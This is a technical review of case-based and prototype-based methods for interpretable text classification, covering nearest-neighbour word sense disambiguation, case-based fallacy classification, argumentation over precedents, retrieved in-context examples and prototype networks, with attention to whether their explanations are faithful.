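If a word has 20 examples of one sense and two of another, the rare sense can never win with k = 10 and no limit. Even if its two examples are the closest, the other eight neighbours have the common sense, and the vote is 8 to 2. With the limit, k′ is 2, so the rare sense wins 2 to 0 when its examples are the two closest. The limit can also discard useful evidence. If the case base held a single example of a third sense, k′ would fall to 1, and only the closest example would decide the sense of each use.

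The limit also keeps the explanations short. It averaged about three sentences per word in three of the four training sets and about eight in the fourth, so every vote could usually fit on one screen.

The results depended heavily on the language model. On the SensEval-2 test, with one neighbour and the same training sentences, BERT's embeddings had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 76.1, compared with 67.6 for ELMo and 65.3 for Flair, both older models. When Wiedemann and colleagues plotted the uses of "bank", several senses formed separate clusters only in BERT's embeddings.

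For each test, the table compares the best BERT result with the results of the best earlier system and of always choosing the most frequent sense. The SensEval tests cover a selected set of words and come with their own training sentences, while the SemEval tests cover running text and use training sentences from other sources.

| Test | Training examples per word and sense | Most frequent sense | BERT neighbours | Best earlier system |
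|---|---|---|---|---|
| SensEval-2 | 11.2 | 54.8 | 76.5 | 66.9 |
| SensEval-3 | 32.6 | 59.0 | 80.1 | 73.4 |
| SemEval-2007, coarse senses | 5.4 | 70.9 | 81.2 | 90.6 |
| SemEval-2007, fine senses | 6.8 | 48.4 | 60.9 | 71.4 |

The nearest-neighbour vote won clearly on the first two tests and lost by about ten points on the other two. Part of the loss came from comparing nouns with verbs, so that a sentence about people who "balloon" could match one about a balloon. Restricting the search to the same part of speech raised the last two scores to 85.3 and 63.2, still well behind the winning system, by Vial and colleagues. That system also took BERT embeddings as its input, but it trained a neural classifier on them, which can learn which parts of the embedding indicate the sense, while a nearest-neighbour vote weights every part equally.

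### Wrong matches and missing senses

If no labelled example closely matches the new sentence in the right sense, the nearest one may resemble it in some other respect. Wiedemann and colleagues found that BERT's similarities depend heavily on the structure and subject of the whole sentence. One error matched a sentence about a marine throwing a grenade into a river at a "grass bank" with one about guns along a "river bank", apparently because both had a military setting. WordNet labels one bank as a long ridge and the other as sloping land, a distinction that many readers would not make.

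The program also made more impressive matches, such as correctly pairing "a little earthy bank" with a huge bank of snow, although "bank" is the only informative word the descriptions share.

One of the reported errors looks more like a labelling mistake. It pairs a sentence about a company that has "a prime land bank" with one about a company that doesn't have "much of a land bank". The first is labelled "financial institution" and the second "supply or stock", so the match counts as wrong. But both sentences seem to be about a stock of land for building, so the retrieval was probably right and the first label wrong. A reader can see this by comparing the two sentences, but not from the score.

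Wiedemann and colleagues attribute the weak results on running text mainly to having too few examples of each sense. Their comparison does not isolate that cause, because the training and test sentences also came from different kinds of text. Coverage seems to matter too. Their second source of training data, a corpus of WordNet definitions whose words are labelled with senses, has slightly fewer examples per sense than SemCor (5.4 against 6.8) but includes about 207,000 combinations of word and sense, against SemCor's 34,000. On the coarse test with one neighbour, it gave 81.1 and SemCor gave 73.6. On the fine test, SemCor did better, but the two were about level when the search was limited to one part of speech.

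Loureiro and Jorge (2019), in *LIAAD at SemDeep-5 Challenge*, handled senses that have no labelled uses by replacing individual cases with one vector per sense. Their system averages the BERT embeddings of a sense's labelled uses. If there are none, it borrows an average from related senses, starting with synonyms and moving up WordNet's hierarchy to broader categories. It then attaches an embedding of the dictionary definition. A new use of the word gets the sense with the most similar vector. This method covers all of WordNet's more than 117,000 senses, and Loureiro and Jorge reported the best results of the time. For a sense with a borrowed vector, however, the only text the system could show about that sense is its definition.

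### Languages with few labelled sentences

Case-based reasoning needs no training beyond storing examples, so it might suit languages with few labelled sentences. Himdweep Walia, Ajay Rana and Vineet Kansal proposed a case-based model in 2019 for Punjabi written in the Gurmukhi script. Walia's doctoral thesis, *Word Sense Disambiguation For Punjabi Language Using Intelligent Techniques* (Walia, 2020), develops the idea. According to its abstract, the method combines case-based reasoning with an unsupervised technique, which groups uses of a word by context without needing labels. Walia calls the results "above moderate" and expects them to improve as the case repository grows, but the abstract gives no accuracy figure. It also doesn't mention any test of whether the retrieved cases help a reader understand the choice of sense, so any claim that the model is interpretable rests on its design.

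Mir and Lawaye (2024), in *Word sense disambiguation corpus for Kashmiri*, survey labelled collections for Indian languages and find that most are small and private. Walia and colleagues built a collection for 100 ambiguous Punjabi words in 2018. Private collections are a particular problem for case-based reasoning because outsiders cannot check the precedents on which its answers depend.

More labelled sentences seem to help. Mir and Lawaye cite a study of Assamese in which a Naive Bayes classifier scored 71% with about 2,700 sentences and gained another 7% with 3,500. For Kashmiri, they labelled 19,854 sentences covering 124 words, or about 160 per word, and compared five algorithms, including a nearest-neighbour classifier. A support vector machine, which learns a boundary between the senses, beat the other four with bags of words, and a neural network did best with word embeddings. The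 embeddings came from Word2Vec, an older model that gives a word the same numbers in every sentence, so the result does not show how Wiedemann's method would perform in Kashmiri.

Some collections are designed so that no sense is rare. One for Bengali has ten paragraphs for every sense of every word, so Wiedemann's limit would always allow ten votes. But ordinary text is not balanced this way, and a system tested only on such a collection could look better at rare senses than it would be with naturally occurring examples.

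### Large language models and retrieved sentences

Large language models can choose a sense without any labelled examples of the word. The prompt in *Integrating Symbolic Natural Language Understanding and Language Models for Word Sense Disambiguation* (2025) contains a sentence such as "The traffic light turned yellow", a numbered list of possible meanings of "turn", including "becoming" and "submitting", and an instruction to reply with only the option number. This is convenient for a program that needs only the sense, but the answer includes no reason for the choice.

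*Inspicio* (2026), a paper on finding word senses in historical languages, reports from recent tests of large language models that larger models are more accurate, that the wording of the prompt matters, and that rare or subtle senses remain difficult. Meconi and colleagues found in 2025 that the best models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, performed nearly as well as specialised systems trained on labelled data but worse than expert human annotators. In the same year, Basile and colleagues found that a medium-sized model with further training on the task could outperform much larger models without it. Labelled sentences were thus still useful, but for training rather than as cases to retrieve. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and much stronger models have appeared since, so the gap to human experts may well have narrowed or closed.

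A prompt can include examples too. According to *Inspicio*, adding definitions and asking the model to reason step by step improves accuracy further. A program could also search a case base for the most similar labelled uses of the word and put them into the prompt. There is little evidence yet on how much this retrieval improves word sense disambiguation compared with definitions alone or a fixed set of examples.

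Retrieved sentences in a prompt also may not explain the answer, because a language model can ignore them and rely on what it learned in training. The deletion test that separates a pipeline from a twin is useful here too. If the answer stays the same after the program removes every example of the chosen sense, the model probably did not need them.

Every sense listed in a dictionary has a definition, so using definitions avoids the problem of missing precedents. A definition gives the meaning of the chosen sense, which may be all a language learner wants. However, it is the same for every sentence, so it does not explain why the system chose that sense here. A retrieved sentence shows the word used in a comparable context, with a label that a person assigned, and the reader can dispute either the comparison or the label, as with the two land banks.

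A reason written by a language model can be more specific than either. For Suzuki's vehicles, the model could write that factories produce cars and trucks, whereas a reader given a retrieved sentence about another carmaker would have to work out which words mattered. But the model's reason may be plausible without being faithful. With the vote over BERT embeddings, the reader at least knows which sentences decided the sense, even if they have to guess that two uses of "bank" matched because both had soldiers nearby.

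## Adapting retrieved cases instead of copying their labels

A nearest-neighbour vote can only copy labels, so it goes wrong when the closest stored text shares the new text's subject but not its label. This happens often with logical fallacies. For example, "People who don't support the proposed minimum wage increase hate the poor" distorts an opponent's position. The most similar stored argument might instead be a personal attack, such as a claim that a candidate who wants to raise the minimum wage isn't smart enough to run a business. A system that adapts cases may still retrieve that argument, but it uses a further step to determine what, if anything, the argument contributes to the new label. Researchers have used trained neural networks, explicit rules or large language models for this step. Users can read the reason for a label directly from explicit rules, but they need experiments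 to find out how a retrieved case affected the label given by a neural network or language model.

### A neural network that reads the retrieved case

*Case-Based Reasoning with Language Models for Classification of Logical Fallacies* (Sourati, Ilievski and colleagues, 2023) describes a network trained to recognise thirteen fallacies. These include ad hominem (attacking the person instead of the argument), false dilemma (offering two options when there are more) and false causality. The system consists of a retriever, an adapter and a classifier.

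The retriever is SimCSE, a language model trained to give sentences with similar meanings similar embeddings. It finds the k stored arguments with the highest cosine similarity to the new one. SimCSE stays frozen while the rest of the system is trained, so it cannot learn to prefer arguments with the same flaw over arguments on the same subject. The system then joins the new argument, a separator, and the retrieved arguments, in that order.

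The adapter weighs the parts of this joined text. A second language model encodes the new argument and the joined text separately, each as a list of vectors, roughly one per word. The network computes "queries" (Q) from the new argument's vectors, and "keys" (K) and "values" (V) from those of the joined text. It then combines them by attention:

A = softmax(QKᵀ)V

The product QKᵀ scores every word of the joined text against every word of the new argument. The softmax function turns each row of scores into weights that add up to 1, and A contains the weighted averages of the values. Eight such calculations run in parallel. The classifier, a small two-layer network, converts the result into a probability for each fallacy. The adapter and the classifier are trained together on labelled arguments.

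This design does not force the network to use the retrieved case. The joined text includes the new argument, so the network may put most of its attention weight on that argument's words. Sourati and colleagues describe the stored cases as labelled, but their formula for the joined text contains no labels. If the network never receives the retrieved case's label, it cannot copy that label.

### Adding what an argument leaves unsaid

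Arguments can resemble each other in subject, purpose or logical form, and comparing their plain texts tends to favour matches in subject. Sourati and colleagues therefore added one of four kinds of text to each argument. In their example, the argument is "There was a thunderstorm with rain therefore I did not finish my homework". The counterargument is that the speaker may have had other reasons, such as tiredness. The goal is to justify the unfinished homework. The explanation is that the argument presents two events as cause and effect when they may be unrelated. The structure replaces the content with letters, giving "There was an X with Y therefore I did not do Z."

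For five sample arguments, the researchers wrote the structures by hand and ChatGPT wrote the other additions. Codex, another OpenAI model, then wrote the rest of the additions with those samples in its prompt. The system adds the same kind of text to the new argument and to every stored one, so the addition affects both retrieval and adaptation.

The best version, which combined Google's language model ELECTRA with counterarguments, reached an F1 score of 0.657 on LOGIC, a set of arguments about everyday subjects, compared with 0.599 for ELECTRA alone. On LOGIC Climate, a harder set about climate change that was not used in training, F1 rose from 0.217 to 0.270. Two other language models, RoBERTa and BERT, improved by 5.9 and 2.5 points on LOGIC. Codex scored only 0.386 on LOGIC when its prompt contained one example of each fallacy. All these models date from 2023 or earlier.

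The table gives the results for ELECTRA with one retrieved case. The columns on attention and matching labels refer to LOGIC.

| Text added to each argument | F1 on LOGIC | F1 on LOGIC without attention | F1 on LOGIC Climate | Predictions that match the retrieved case's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.635 | 0.555 | 0.242 | 23% |
| Counterargument | 0.657 | 0.567 | 0.270 | 22% |
| Goal | 0.621 | 0.568 | 0.222 | 20% |
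| Structure | 0.618 | 0.612 | 0.269 | 25% |
| Explanation | 0.578 | 0.491 | 0.237 | 45% |

More than half of the improvement on LOGIC came without any added text. The poor result for explanations is surprising because they come close to naming the fallacy. For example, the explanation for the thunderstorm is almost a definition of false causality.

For fallacies, F1 fell as the number of retrieved cases rose from one to five and as the case base grew from 10% to 100% of its full size, although it always stayed above that of ELECTRA alone. Sourati and colleagues suggest that additional cases overwhelm the network and that a larger case base makes it sensitive to insignificant details. In the census project, by contrast, a larger case base raised accuracy. A system that relied on precedents should benefit from having closer ones available, so the result for fallacies suggests that the network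 was using the cases in some other way.

The attention layer seems essential. When the joined text went straight to the classifier, F1 with counterarguments dropped to 0.567, below ELECTRA alone. But the layer also adds trainable weights that plain ELECTRA lacks, and these may account for part of the improvement. A fairer baseline would keep the attention layer and leave out the retrieved case.

### What the retrieved case explains

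Sourati and colleagues call their system natively explainable because it retrieves and processes similar cases as part of making the prediction. The case is an input to the decision, whereas a twin-system displays its case afterwards. But with counterarguments, the predicted label matched the retrieved case's label only 22% of the time, and 7% of the time on the climate arguments. So a user would usually see an argument with one fallacy as the reason for predicting another. Some of the matches may be coincidence, since the retrieved case had the correct label 21% of the time and the network was right about two times in three.

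With explanations added, the match rose to 45% on LOGIC and 48% on LOGIC Climate. But the retrieved label was correct for only 28% of the arguments in LOGIC and 9% in LOGIC Climate, so following it often led to errors. The version whose displayed cases best matched its answers was the least accurate on LOGIC.

In one published example, Megan got an A on a test while wearing a Donald Duck shirt and now wears it to class every day. The correct label is false causality. When the system used explanations, it retrieved a nearly perfect analogy, an argument by someone who credits candy bars and soda for an A in history, but it chose "fallacy of relevance". When it used counterarguments, it retrieved a general remark that many factors affect a student's grade, and it chose correctly. Most readers would find the candy bar argument the more convincing precedent, even though the system chose the wrong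 label when it retrieved it.

Sourati and colleagues conclude that the cases help indirectly, by supplying abstractions, alternative possibilities or an analysis of the writer's goal. This is plausible, but their ablations do not show which of these the network uses, if any. Researchers could replace each retrieved case with a random one and count how many predictions change. If few did, the choice of case would hardly matter. They could also change either the subject of the retrieved case or its fallacy, while keeping the other the same, to see which affects the label. Testing a version with the new argument's own counterargument but no retrieved case would separate the effect of the added text from that of the retrieved case.

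Jeong, Jang and Park (2025) ran a similar experiment to this last one in *Large Language Models Are Better Logical Fallacy Reasoners*. They had a language model write a counterargument, explanation or goal for the new argument and turn it into a question about the argument. They then gave RoBERTa the argument and the question, with no retrieved cases. With questions based on explanations, RoBERTa's F1 on LOGIC was 0.79, compared with 0.71 when they ran the code from the 2023 study. These scores are not comparable with those in the table because they average F1 equally over the fallacies. Explanations helped most and counterarguments least, the reverse of the earlier finding.

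Added text can therefore help without a retrieved case, and how much it helps depends on how a system generates and uses it. Retrieval can still be useful, as on a dataset of propaganda in news articles, where the case-based system scored higher, 0.91 to 0.84. Other methods compare an argument with something more general than a single case, such as learned prototypes or, in *Beyond Logical Forms* (2026), patterns that language models extract from many fallacious examples.

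### Debates between past cases

In 2016 Kristijonas Čyras, Ken Satoh and Francesca Toni introduced abstract argumentation for case-based reasoning (AA-CBR), which uses explicit rules to decide which precedents count. Like the legal programs, it represents a case as a set of factors with an outcome. One of the two possible outcomes is the default, which applies when no precedent counts against it.

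A past case "attacks" another if it has the opposite outcome and all of the other's factors plus at least one more, unless a third case with the attacker's outcome lies between the two in specificity. The new case attacks every past case that has a factor the new case lacks. The system first accepts every case that nothing attacks. It then adds cases whose attackers are all attacked by accepted cases, and repeats this step until it can add no more. The system predicts the default outcome if the default case is accepted, and the other outcome if it is not.

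*Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases* (Fungwacharakorn, Zin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the rules with credit card applications. A bank rejected one applicant with a limited credit history. It approved another who had a limited credit history and insufficient income, but a long and stable employment history. A new applicant has a limited credit history and a good relationship with the bank.

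If the default is approval, the past rejection attacks it. The past approval attacks that rejection, because it has the same factor and two more, insufficient income and a long employment history. The new applicant has neither of these, so the past approval does not apply. The past rejection therefore defeats the default, and the system rejects the application.

This chain of attacks also explains the result. In *Data-Empowered Argumentation for Dialectically Explainable Predictions*, Cocarascu, Stylianou and colleagues present it as a dispute tree, in which a proponent defends the default and an opponent challenges it. The tree can show what would have changed the result. If the new applicant also had insufficient income and a long employment history, the past approval would apply and the system would approve the application.

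A reader who follows this reasoning can also spot its faults. Suppose the new applicant had the long employment history and an adequate income. The system would still reject the application, because the past approval includes insufficient income as a factor and the new applicant's case does not. AA-CBR makes this mistake because it has no information about which factors favour an applicant, whereas IBP, the program for trade secret disputes, uses the side that each factor favours.

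According to *Monotonicity and Noise-Tolerance in Case-Based Reasoning with Abstract Argumentation (with Appendix)* (2021), versions of AA-CBR have also predicted and explained the passage of bills in the UK Parliament. Cocarascu and colleagues applied the approach to tables, images and text, and found it competitive with decision trees. They first reduced each item to a small set of yes-or-no features, so readers can follow the debate only if they understand those features.

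Some past cases, known as "spikes", play no part in any AA-CBR debate because no chain of attacks connects them to the default. *Supported Abstract Argumentation for Case-Based Reasoning* (2025) includes them by letting cases with the same outcome support one another.

### Language models as judges of relevance

AA-CBR normally requires someone to identify the factors in every past case. Fungwacharakorn and colleagues avoid this with AAM-CBR, in which only the new case needs a list of factors and the past cases remain ordinary text. For each past case, a language model judges whether the new case's factors cover the situation described. If they do, the model identifies the factors the two cases share. AA-CBR's rules then use these factors to determine the new case's outcome.

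The test used artificial credit card applications with ten possible factors. Each of 50 test sets had ten past cases and five new ones, with six to ten factors each. An answer counted as correct if it matched what AA-CBR would predict from the true factors, so the test did not measure whether the decisions were sensible.

With GPT-4o and new cases that had all ten factors, AAM-CBR was right 98% of the time when the default was rejection and 96% when it was approval. With all the cases in a single prompt, GPT-4o scored at most 28% and 80%. When new cases had six factors, AAM-CBR scored 24% and 46%, while the best single prompts scored 64% and 60%. Guessing between the two outcomes would average 50%.

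Fungwacharakorn and colleagues conclude that explicit rules become more important as the number of factors grows, but judging relevance also becomes easier. A random past case has a 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ chance of being relevant to a new case with n of the ten factors, which is about 6% for six factors and 100% for ten. The researchers report that the models were biased towards judging cases relevant. With ten factors, that answer is always right, so the high scores are little evidence that the models can judge relevance.

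The debate still shows exactly how the system got from these judgements to its prediction. A user who doubts the result has to read the past cases and check whether the model should have included them, much as a lawyer using SMILE and IBP has to check the extracted factors.

### Retrieved examples in a prompt

Large language models allow a simpler method. A program puts the labelled texts most similar to the new text into the prompt, and the model labels the new text. *In-Context Learning for Text Classification with Many Labels* (2023) describes this procedure, measuring similarity by the cosine between sentence embeddings. The program's search corresponds to the retrieval step of the case-based reasoning cycle, and the model's labelling corresponds to the reuse step. *CBR-RAG* (2024) draws the same parallel for a system that answers legal questions. However, putting examples in the prompt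 does not determine whether or how the model reuses them.

The most similar examples are not always the most useful. *Can Jev Improve Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning?* (Song, Li and Xu, 2026) retrieved the 20 most similar examples for each text and used Jev, a type of language model specialised in estimating the probabilities of decisions, to judge whether each one would help classify the text. Giving two small language models the eight examples that Jev rated highest, instead of the eight most similar, raised average accuracy on five datasets by 3.3 to 6.3 points.

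Jev processes the new text and the example's label together, so it may be more likely to select examples with the label it would already assign. If so, part of the classification happens during selection, and the examples shown partly reflect Jev's own prediction.

### Whether the answer depends on the examples

In early experiments, *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) found that replacing the labels of the examples in a prompt with random ones lowered accuracy only slightly. The examples seemed to work mainly by showing the model the possible labels, the type of text and the format of the answer.

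Labels have a stronger effect when the examples are very similar to the input. In *Z-ICL* (2022), when the prompt contained the text to be classified, models repeated its label over 90% of the time if it was correct and over 70% if it was wrong. Retrieval selects close matches, so the labels of retrieved examples may matter more than those of random examples. *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?* (2024) likewise found that retrieved examples usually have the correct label and that models often follow it. However, *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) systematically inverted labels, for instance by swapping "positive" and "negative", and concluded that small models cannot reverse their answers to match.

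Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, tested how retrieved examples affect classification. They used sentences from party manifestos in 49 categories, reports of political violence in Pakistan in 12 categories, and news articles about protests. For Mistral-7B, a small open model, adding retrieved examples to the category definitions raised F1 from 0.404 to 0.551 on the manifestos and from 0.548 to 0.774 on the violence reports. A plain vote among the same examples scored 0.515 and 0.760, achieving 75% and 93% of those gains. Randomly chosen examples did not help on the manifestos, where F1 was 0.396. Part of the benefit of retrieval on the manifestos came from examples taken from the same manifesto as the sentence being classified, and F1 fell to 0.483 without them.

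Mishra and colleagues then exchanged two labels in the retrieved examples, such as "assassination" and "terrorism", and left the texts unchanged. They counted how many texts that the model had previously given one of these labels now received the other. For Llama 3.3 70B, a larger model from Meta, the results were:

| Dataset | Examples only | Examples and original definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Manifestos | 71% | 9% |
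| Protests | 69% | 20% |
| Political violence | 89% | 79% |

This is strong evidence that the model's answers depended on the examples' labels, at least when nothing else in the prompt defined the categories. Adding definitions greatly reduced this dependence for manifestos and protests but not for political violence, so a developer cannot assume that examples explain a model's answers on one task because they did on another. Both models are much weaker than the best ones available in late 2026, which might rely on examples and definitions differently.

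The language model helped most when the retrieved examples had conflicting labels. On manifesto sentences whose retrieved examples all had the same label, the plain vote was right 93.8% of the time and Llama 89.2%. On the quarter of sentences where support for the two leading labels was closest, the vote was right 28.9% of the time and Llama 49.2%. The examples also explain least on these sentences, because the user sees good precedents for two labels but not why the model preferred one of them.

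Some prompts also leave the retrieval to the model. Wilkerson and Leake, in *Case Hallucinations and Steps Toward Repair*, compared this with conventional search on hospital triage, where the label is one of five levels of urgency. Without past cases, ChatGPT and Llama 2 were each right 28% of the time. When a conventional search supplied the most similar past patient, they reached 60% and 56%. Such gains may not carry over to every model. McConomy, Bond and colleagues, in *Can LLMs Reason with Case-Based Structure?*, tested three leading models with prompts that break a task into case-based steps and found that the effects depended on the model.

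When Wilkerson and Leake asked Llama 3 to choose the most similar patients from a list of ten, it altered details such as heart rate or blood pressure in 32% to 68% of its selections. A program that detected the changes and prompted the model to correct them removed most of them, but accuracy often fell. In one setup it dropped from 40% to 28%, a difference of only three of the 25 test patients. Wilkerson and Leake suggest that some of the altered cases had been useful to the model. But an altered case shown to a nurse as an explanation would describe a patient who never existed. A system can avoid this by running the search itself and displaying the stored record instead of the model's copy.

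## Learned prototypes in place of individual cases

A case-based system that keeps every labelled text must search all of them to classify a new one. It may then show the user too many cases to read, or a single case that is mislabelled or odd. Designers therefore sometimes condense the case base into prototypes, each standing for a group of similar cases. In some methods, such as the Bayesian Case Model, every prototype is a real case. In most of the neural networks described here, the network learns each prototype during training as a list of numbers in the same form as a text's embedding. A system can search twenty prototypes quickly, and a person can look through all of them to see what the classifier has learned, which is hardly practical with 20,000 sentences.

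Condensing cases into prototypes also loses information. An idiom that occurs only twice in the training text is unlikely to get a prototype of its own. A learned prototype is also not a text, so the system has to find a real text to show in its place.

### Twenty prototypes and a linear layer

Das, Gupta and colleagues (2022) adapted a type of prototype network first developed for images. Their version, ProtoTEx, classifies sentences from news articles by whether they contain propaganda.

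A pretrained language model, BART-large, encodes the sentence as an embedding x. The network then computes the squared distance from x to each of 20 prototypes by subtracting one list of numbers from the other, squaring the differences and adding them up. A linear layer turns the 20 distances into a score for each class:

score(y) = Σⱼ w(y, j) × ‖x − pⱼ‖²

Here pⱼ is prototype j, and w(y, j) is a learned weight that links it to class y. A softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Das and colleagues left out the constant that a linear layer normally adds, so that all the information in the scores comes through the prototypes.

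Since similar texts have small distances, a prototype that supports a class has a negative weight for it. Suppose a network has one prototype for propaganda and one for ordinary reporting, with weights of −1 and +1 for the propaganda class. A sentence at squared distances of 1 and 4 from these prototypes scores −1 + 4 = 3 for propaganda, mostly because it is far from the ordinary reporting prototype.

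### Keeping prototypes and texts together

Training minimises a sum of three terms:

L = L_ce + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂

L_ce is the cross-entropy, which penalises wrong or hesitant predictions, and the two λs set how much the other terms matter. With m prototypes and n training sentences, those terms are

L₁ = (1/m) Σⱼ minᵢ ‖pⱼ − xᵢ‖²

L₂ = (1/n) Σᵢ minⱼ ‖xᵢ − pⱼ‖²

L₁ is the average distance from each prototype to its closest sentence, so it keeps prototypes near sentences. L₂ is the average distance from each sentence to its closest prototype, so it keeps groups of sentences from having no prototype nearby.

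Training needs both L₁ and L₂. Suppose each embedding is a single number and the sentences lie at 0, 1, 9 and 10. Prototypes at 0, 10 and 100 give a low L₂ of 0.5, but L₁ is 2,700 because the prototype at 100 is far from every sentence. Prototypes at 0 and 1 give an L₁ of 0, but L₂ is 36.25 because the sentences at 9 and 10 are far from both prototypes.

However, neither term stops several prototypes from clustering around the same sentences. Two prototypes at 0 and two at 10 would do exactly as well as one at each. When Das and colleagues retrieved the five closest training sentences for each of their 20 prototypes, the 100 results included only 17 different sentences. They then added instance normalization, which rescales the distances to a common mean and spread before they enter the linear layer. The number of different sentences rose to 88, and almost none was close to more than one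 prototype.

The other main addition is a "negative prototype" for a class that has no features of its own. A propaganda sentence contains something recognisable, such as name-calling or exaggeration, whereas ordinary sentences have little in common except that they lack it. If every prototype represented propaganda, the network could recognise an ordinary sentence only by its distance from all of them. ProtoTEx therefore uses this single prototype for ordinary sentences and the other 19 for propaganda.

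Training alternates between the two classes and between two kinds of update. The first moves the prototypes towards the training sentences. The second keeps the prototypes fixed and trains the encoder and the linear layer, which pulls the sentences towards the prototypes of their own class.

Das and colleagues used a collection of 21,230 sentences, 35.2% of which contained propaganda, and set aside a fifth of them to test the network. Macro F1 in the table is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the two classes.

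| Classifier | F1 for propaganda | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| BART-large alone | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Nearest neighbours with BART-large | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| Prototypes with simple training, no negative prototype | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| ProtoTEx without instance normalization | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| ProtoTEx | 0.64 | 0.75 |

The prototypes were thus almost as accurate as BART alone, and they did clearly better than a vote among individual sentences. The negative prototype's contribution is less clear. The simple version lacks both the negative prototype and the alternating training, so either could explain the improvement from 0.62 to 0.69.

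### What "faithful by design" covers

Das and colleagues call the explanations faithful by design because the prototypes enter the prediction directly, through a linear layer. That is a good argument for the faithfulness of the prototypes, but users see training sentences rather than the prototypes themselves. In the user study, Das and colleagues selected the five prototypes that most influenced each prediction and showed the training sentence closest to each prototype.

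In the deletion test, deleting a prototype removes a term from the scores and may change the label, but deleting the displayed sentence from the collection after training changes only the display, as in a twin-system.

The sentence may also be a poor substitute for the prototype. L₁ rewards a prototype for being close to a sentence but does not force the two to coincide, and a prototype that represents a whole group may lie between several sentences, each with its own subject and wording. In a published example, the new sentence describes a scandal that set off a "feeding frenzy", and one of the displayed sentences describes an investigation as a "witch hunt". Das and colleagues highlighted these phrases themselves, and a reader will naturally connect them, but the network does not indicate which words made either sentence close to the prototype.

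Researchers could measure this loss by replacing each prototype with the embedding of its displayed sentence, keeping the weights the same, and counting how many test labels change. If few did, the sentences would be good substitutes. A quicker check is to compare the distance between a prototype and its displayed sentence with the usual distance between sentences in the same group. Some image networks remove this distance during training by moving each prototype onto its nearest training example.

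A display that omits 15 of the 20 prototypes loses more information. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can mislead, using an image classifier that distinguishes emperor penguins from royal penguins with five prototypes. One photograph has similarities of 1, 3, 1, 8 and 2 to the prototypes. The weights for the emperor class are 10, 10, 7, 0 and 0, giving a score of 47. The weights for the royal class are 0, 0, 5, 10 and 15, giving a score of 115. The explanation displays the strongest match, a royal penguin's beak with a similarity of 8.

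A second photograph has similarities of 6, 7, 1, 8 and 2. Its strongest match is the same beak, with the same similarity, so the explanation is identical. However, the emperor class now has the higher score, 137 to 115.

Soria and colleagues propose a stricter standard, under which an explanation is sufficient only if every input that fits it would get the same label. They check this partly with the known distances between prototypes. If a text is at distance 2 from a displayed prototype, and a hidden prototype is at distance 5 from the displayed one, then the text must be at a distance between 3 and 7 from the hidden one. If the label stays the same for every combination of distances within these limits, the displayed prototypes are sufficient; otherwise, more are needed. The same reasoning should work for ProtoTEx, although instance normalization would complicate the calculation.

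How a system ranks prototypes also matters, because a distant prototype can contribute more to the score than a close one, as the example with weights of −1 and +1 shows. Das and colleagues describe ranking prototypes by closeness to the new sentence, but also call the top ones the most influential.

Because there is only one negative prototype, at least four of the five prototypes shown must be propaganda prototypes, even when the network decides that a sentence is not propaganda. These may accurately explain the decision, but they would probably confuse the user.

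### Imitating a large language model

Prototypes can also explain a classifier that does not use them. In *Learning to Explain*, Wei, Fazli and Zhu (2025) made a twin of a large language model by training a prototype network, ProtoSurE, to reproduce the labels that the language model gives to texts.

ProtoSurE splits a text into sentences and compares the embedding of each one with every prototype. The prototypes start as the centres of clusters of training sentences, and each is displayed as the sentence nearest to it. In an example from the paper, a sentence in a hotel review saying that the room was spotless has a similarity of 0.92 to a prototype about cleanliness. That prototype has a weight of 0.95 for the positive class, so the sentence adds 0.87 to the positive score. A sentence about helpful staff adds 0.70 and one about breakfast adds 0.45, for a total of 2.02. This sentence-by-sentence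 explanation is easier to follow than a single distance for the whole review.

ProtoSurE gave the same label as the language model 89.58% of the time, averaged over four small open language models and four datasets. For about one text in ten, it would be explaining a label that the language model did not choose. Agreement varied widely. It was about 98% with Llama-3.1-8B on hotel reviews, but only about 70% with the smaller Llama-3.2-3B on encyclopedia entries in four categories.

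Agreement on labels is only weak evidence of faithfulness, so Wei and colleagues also used six other measures. Some of these measure how much the language model's prediction changes when the sentences that an explanation rates as important are deleted. ProtoSurE had an average rank of 1.55 among five methods, ahead of integrated gradients, a feature attribution method, at 2.46. This is evidence that ProtoSurE identifies the input sentences that matter to the language model, but not that the model compares them with anything like a cleanliness prototype. Wei and colleagues warn that the explanations are only as faithful as ProtoSurE's approximation of the language model.

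### Building prototypes into a language model

In *Prototype Language Models*, Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) put the prototypes inside the language model instead. Their design, PRISM, changes the last step, in which a language model turns its internal representation of the context, z, into a score for every possible next word. PRISM finds the prototypes most similar to z, keeps a small number of them and expresses z as their weighted sum plus a remainder r:

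z = Σᵢ aᵢpᵢ + r

The weights aᵢ are cosine similarities and cannot be negative. Multiplying by the model's output matrix W gives the scores:

Wz = Σᵢ aᵢ(Wpᵢ) + Wr

Each prototype therefore raises or lowers the scores of a fixed list of words. In a children's story, the words "it can be fixed with a little" activate one prototype that raises the score of "bit", another that raises the scores of practical words such as "help" and "work", and a third that raises the scores of "love" and "care". A user can see how much each prototype contributed to any candidate word's score and look up the training passages closest to that prototype.

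PRISM uses two clustering terms much like L₁ and L₂ to keep the prototypes near real contexts. Ley and colleagues chose not to move each prototype onto a training example, because one context in the training text has only one next word, whereas a prototype should represent a range of plausible ones. Instead, they measure the average similarity between each prototype and the closest context in a large sample of text. In a small model trained on children's stories, the clustering terms raised this average from 0.179 to 0.987, while the prediction loss grew only from 1.2435 to 1.2513. When they attached prototypes to an already trained model, the best similarity was 0.473, so prototypes added afterwards are much less closely tied to real text.

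The remainder r is a part of the prediction that no prototype explains. Removing it from the small model raised the loss by about 0.64, which nearly doubles the model's perplexity, a measure of its uncertainty about the next word. Removing the prototypes raised the loss by about 8.1. Most of the model's performance therefore comes from the prototypes, but an explanation that leaves out the remainder is incomplete.

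Ley and colleagues trained models with up to 1.6 billion parameters. At that size, with one set of training data, PRISM averaged 48.95% on seven standard tests and an ordinary model averaged 48.89%. With another set, PRISM averaged 47.32% and the ordinary model 49.67%, and PRISM caught up only after training on five times as much text.

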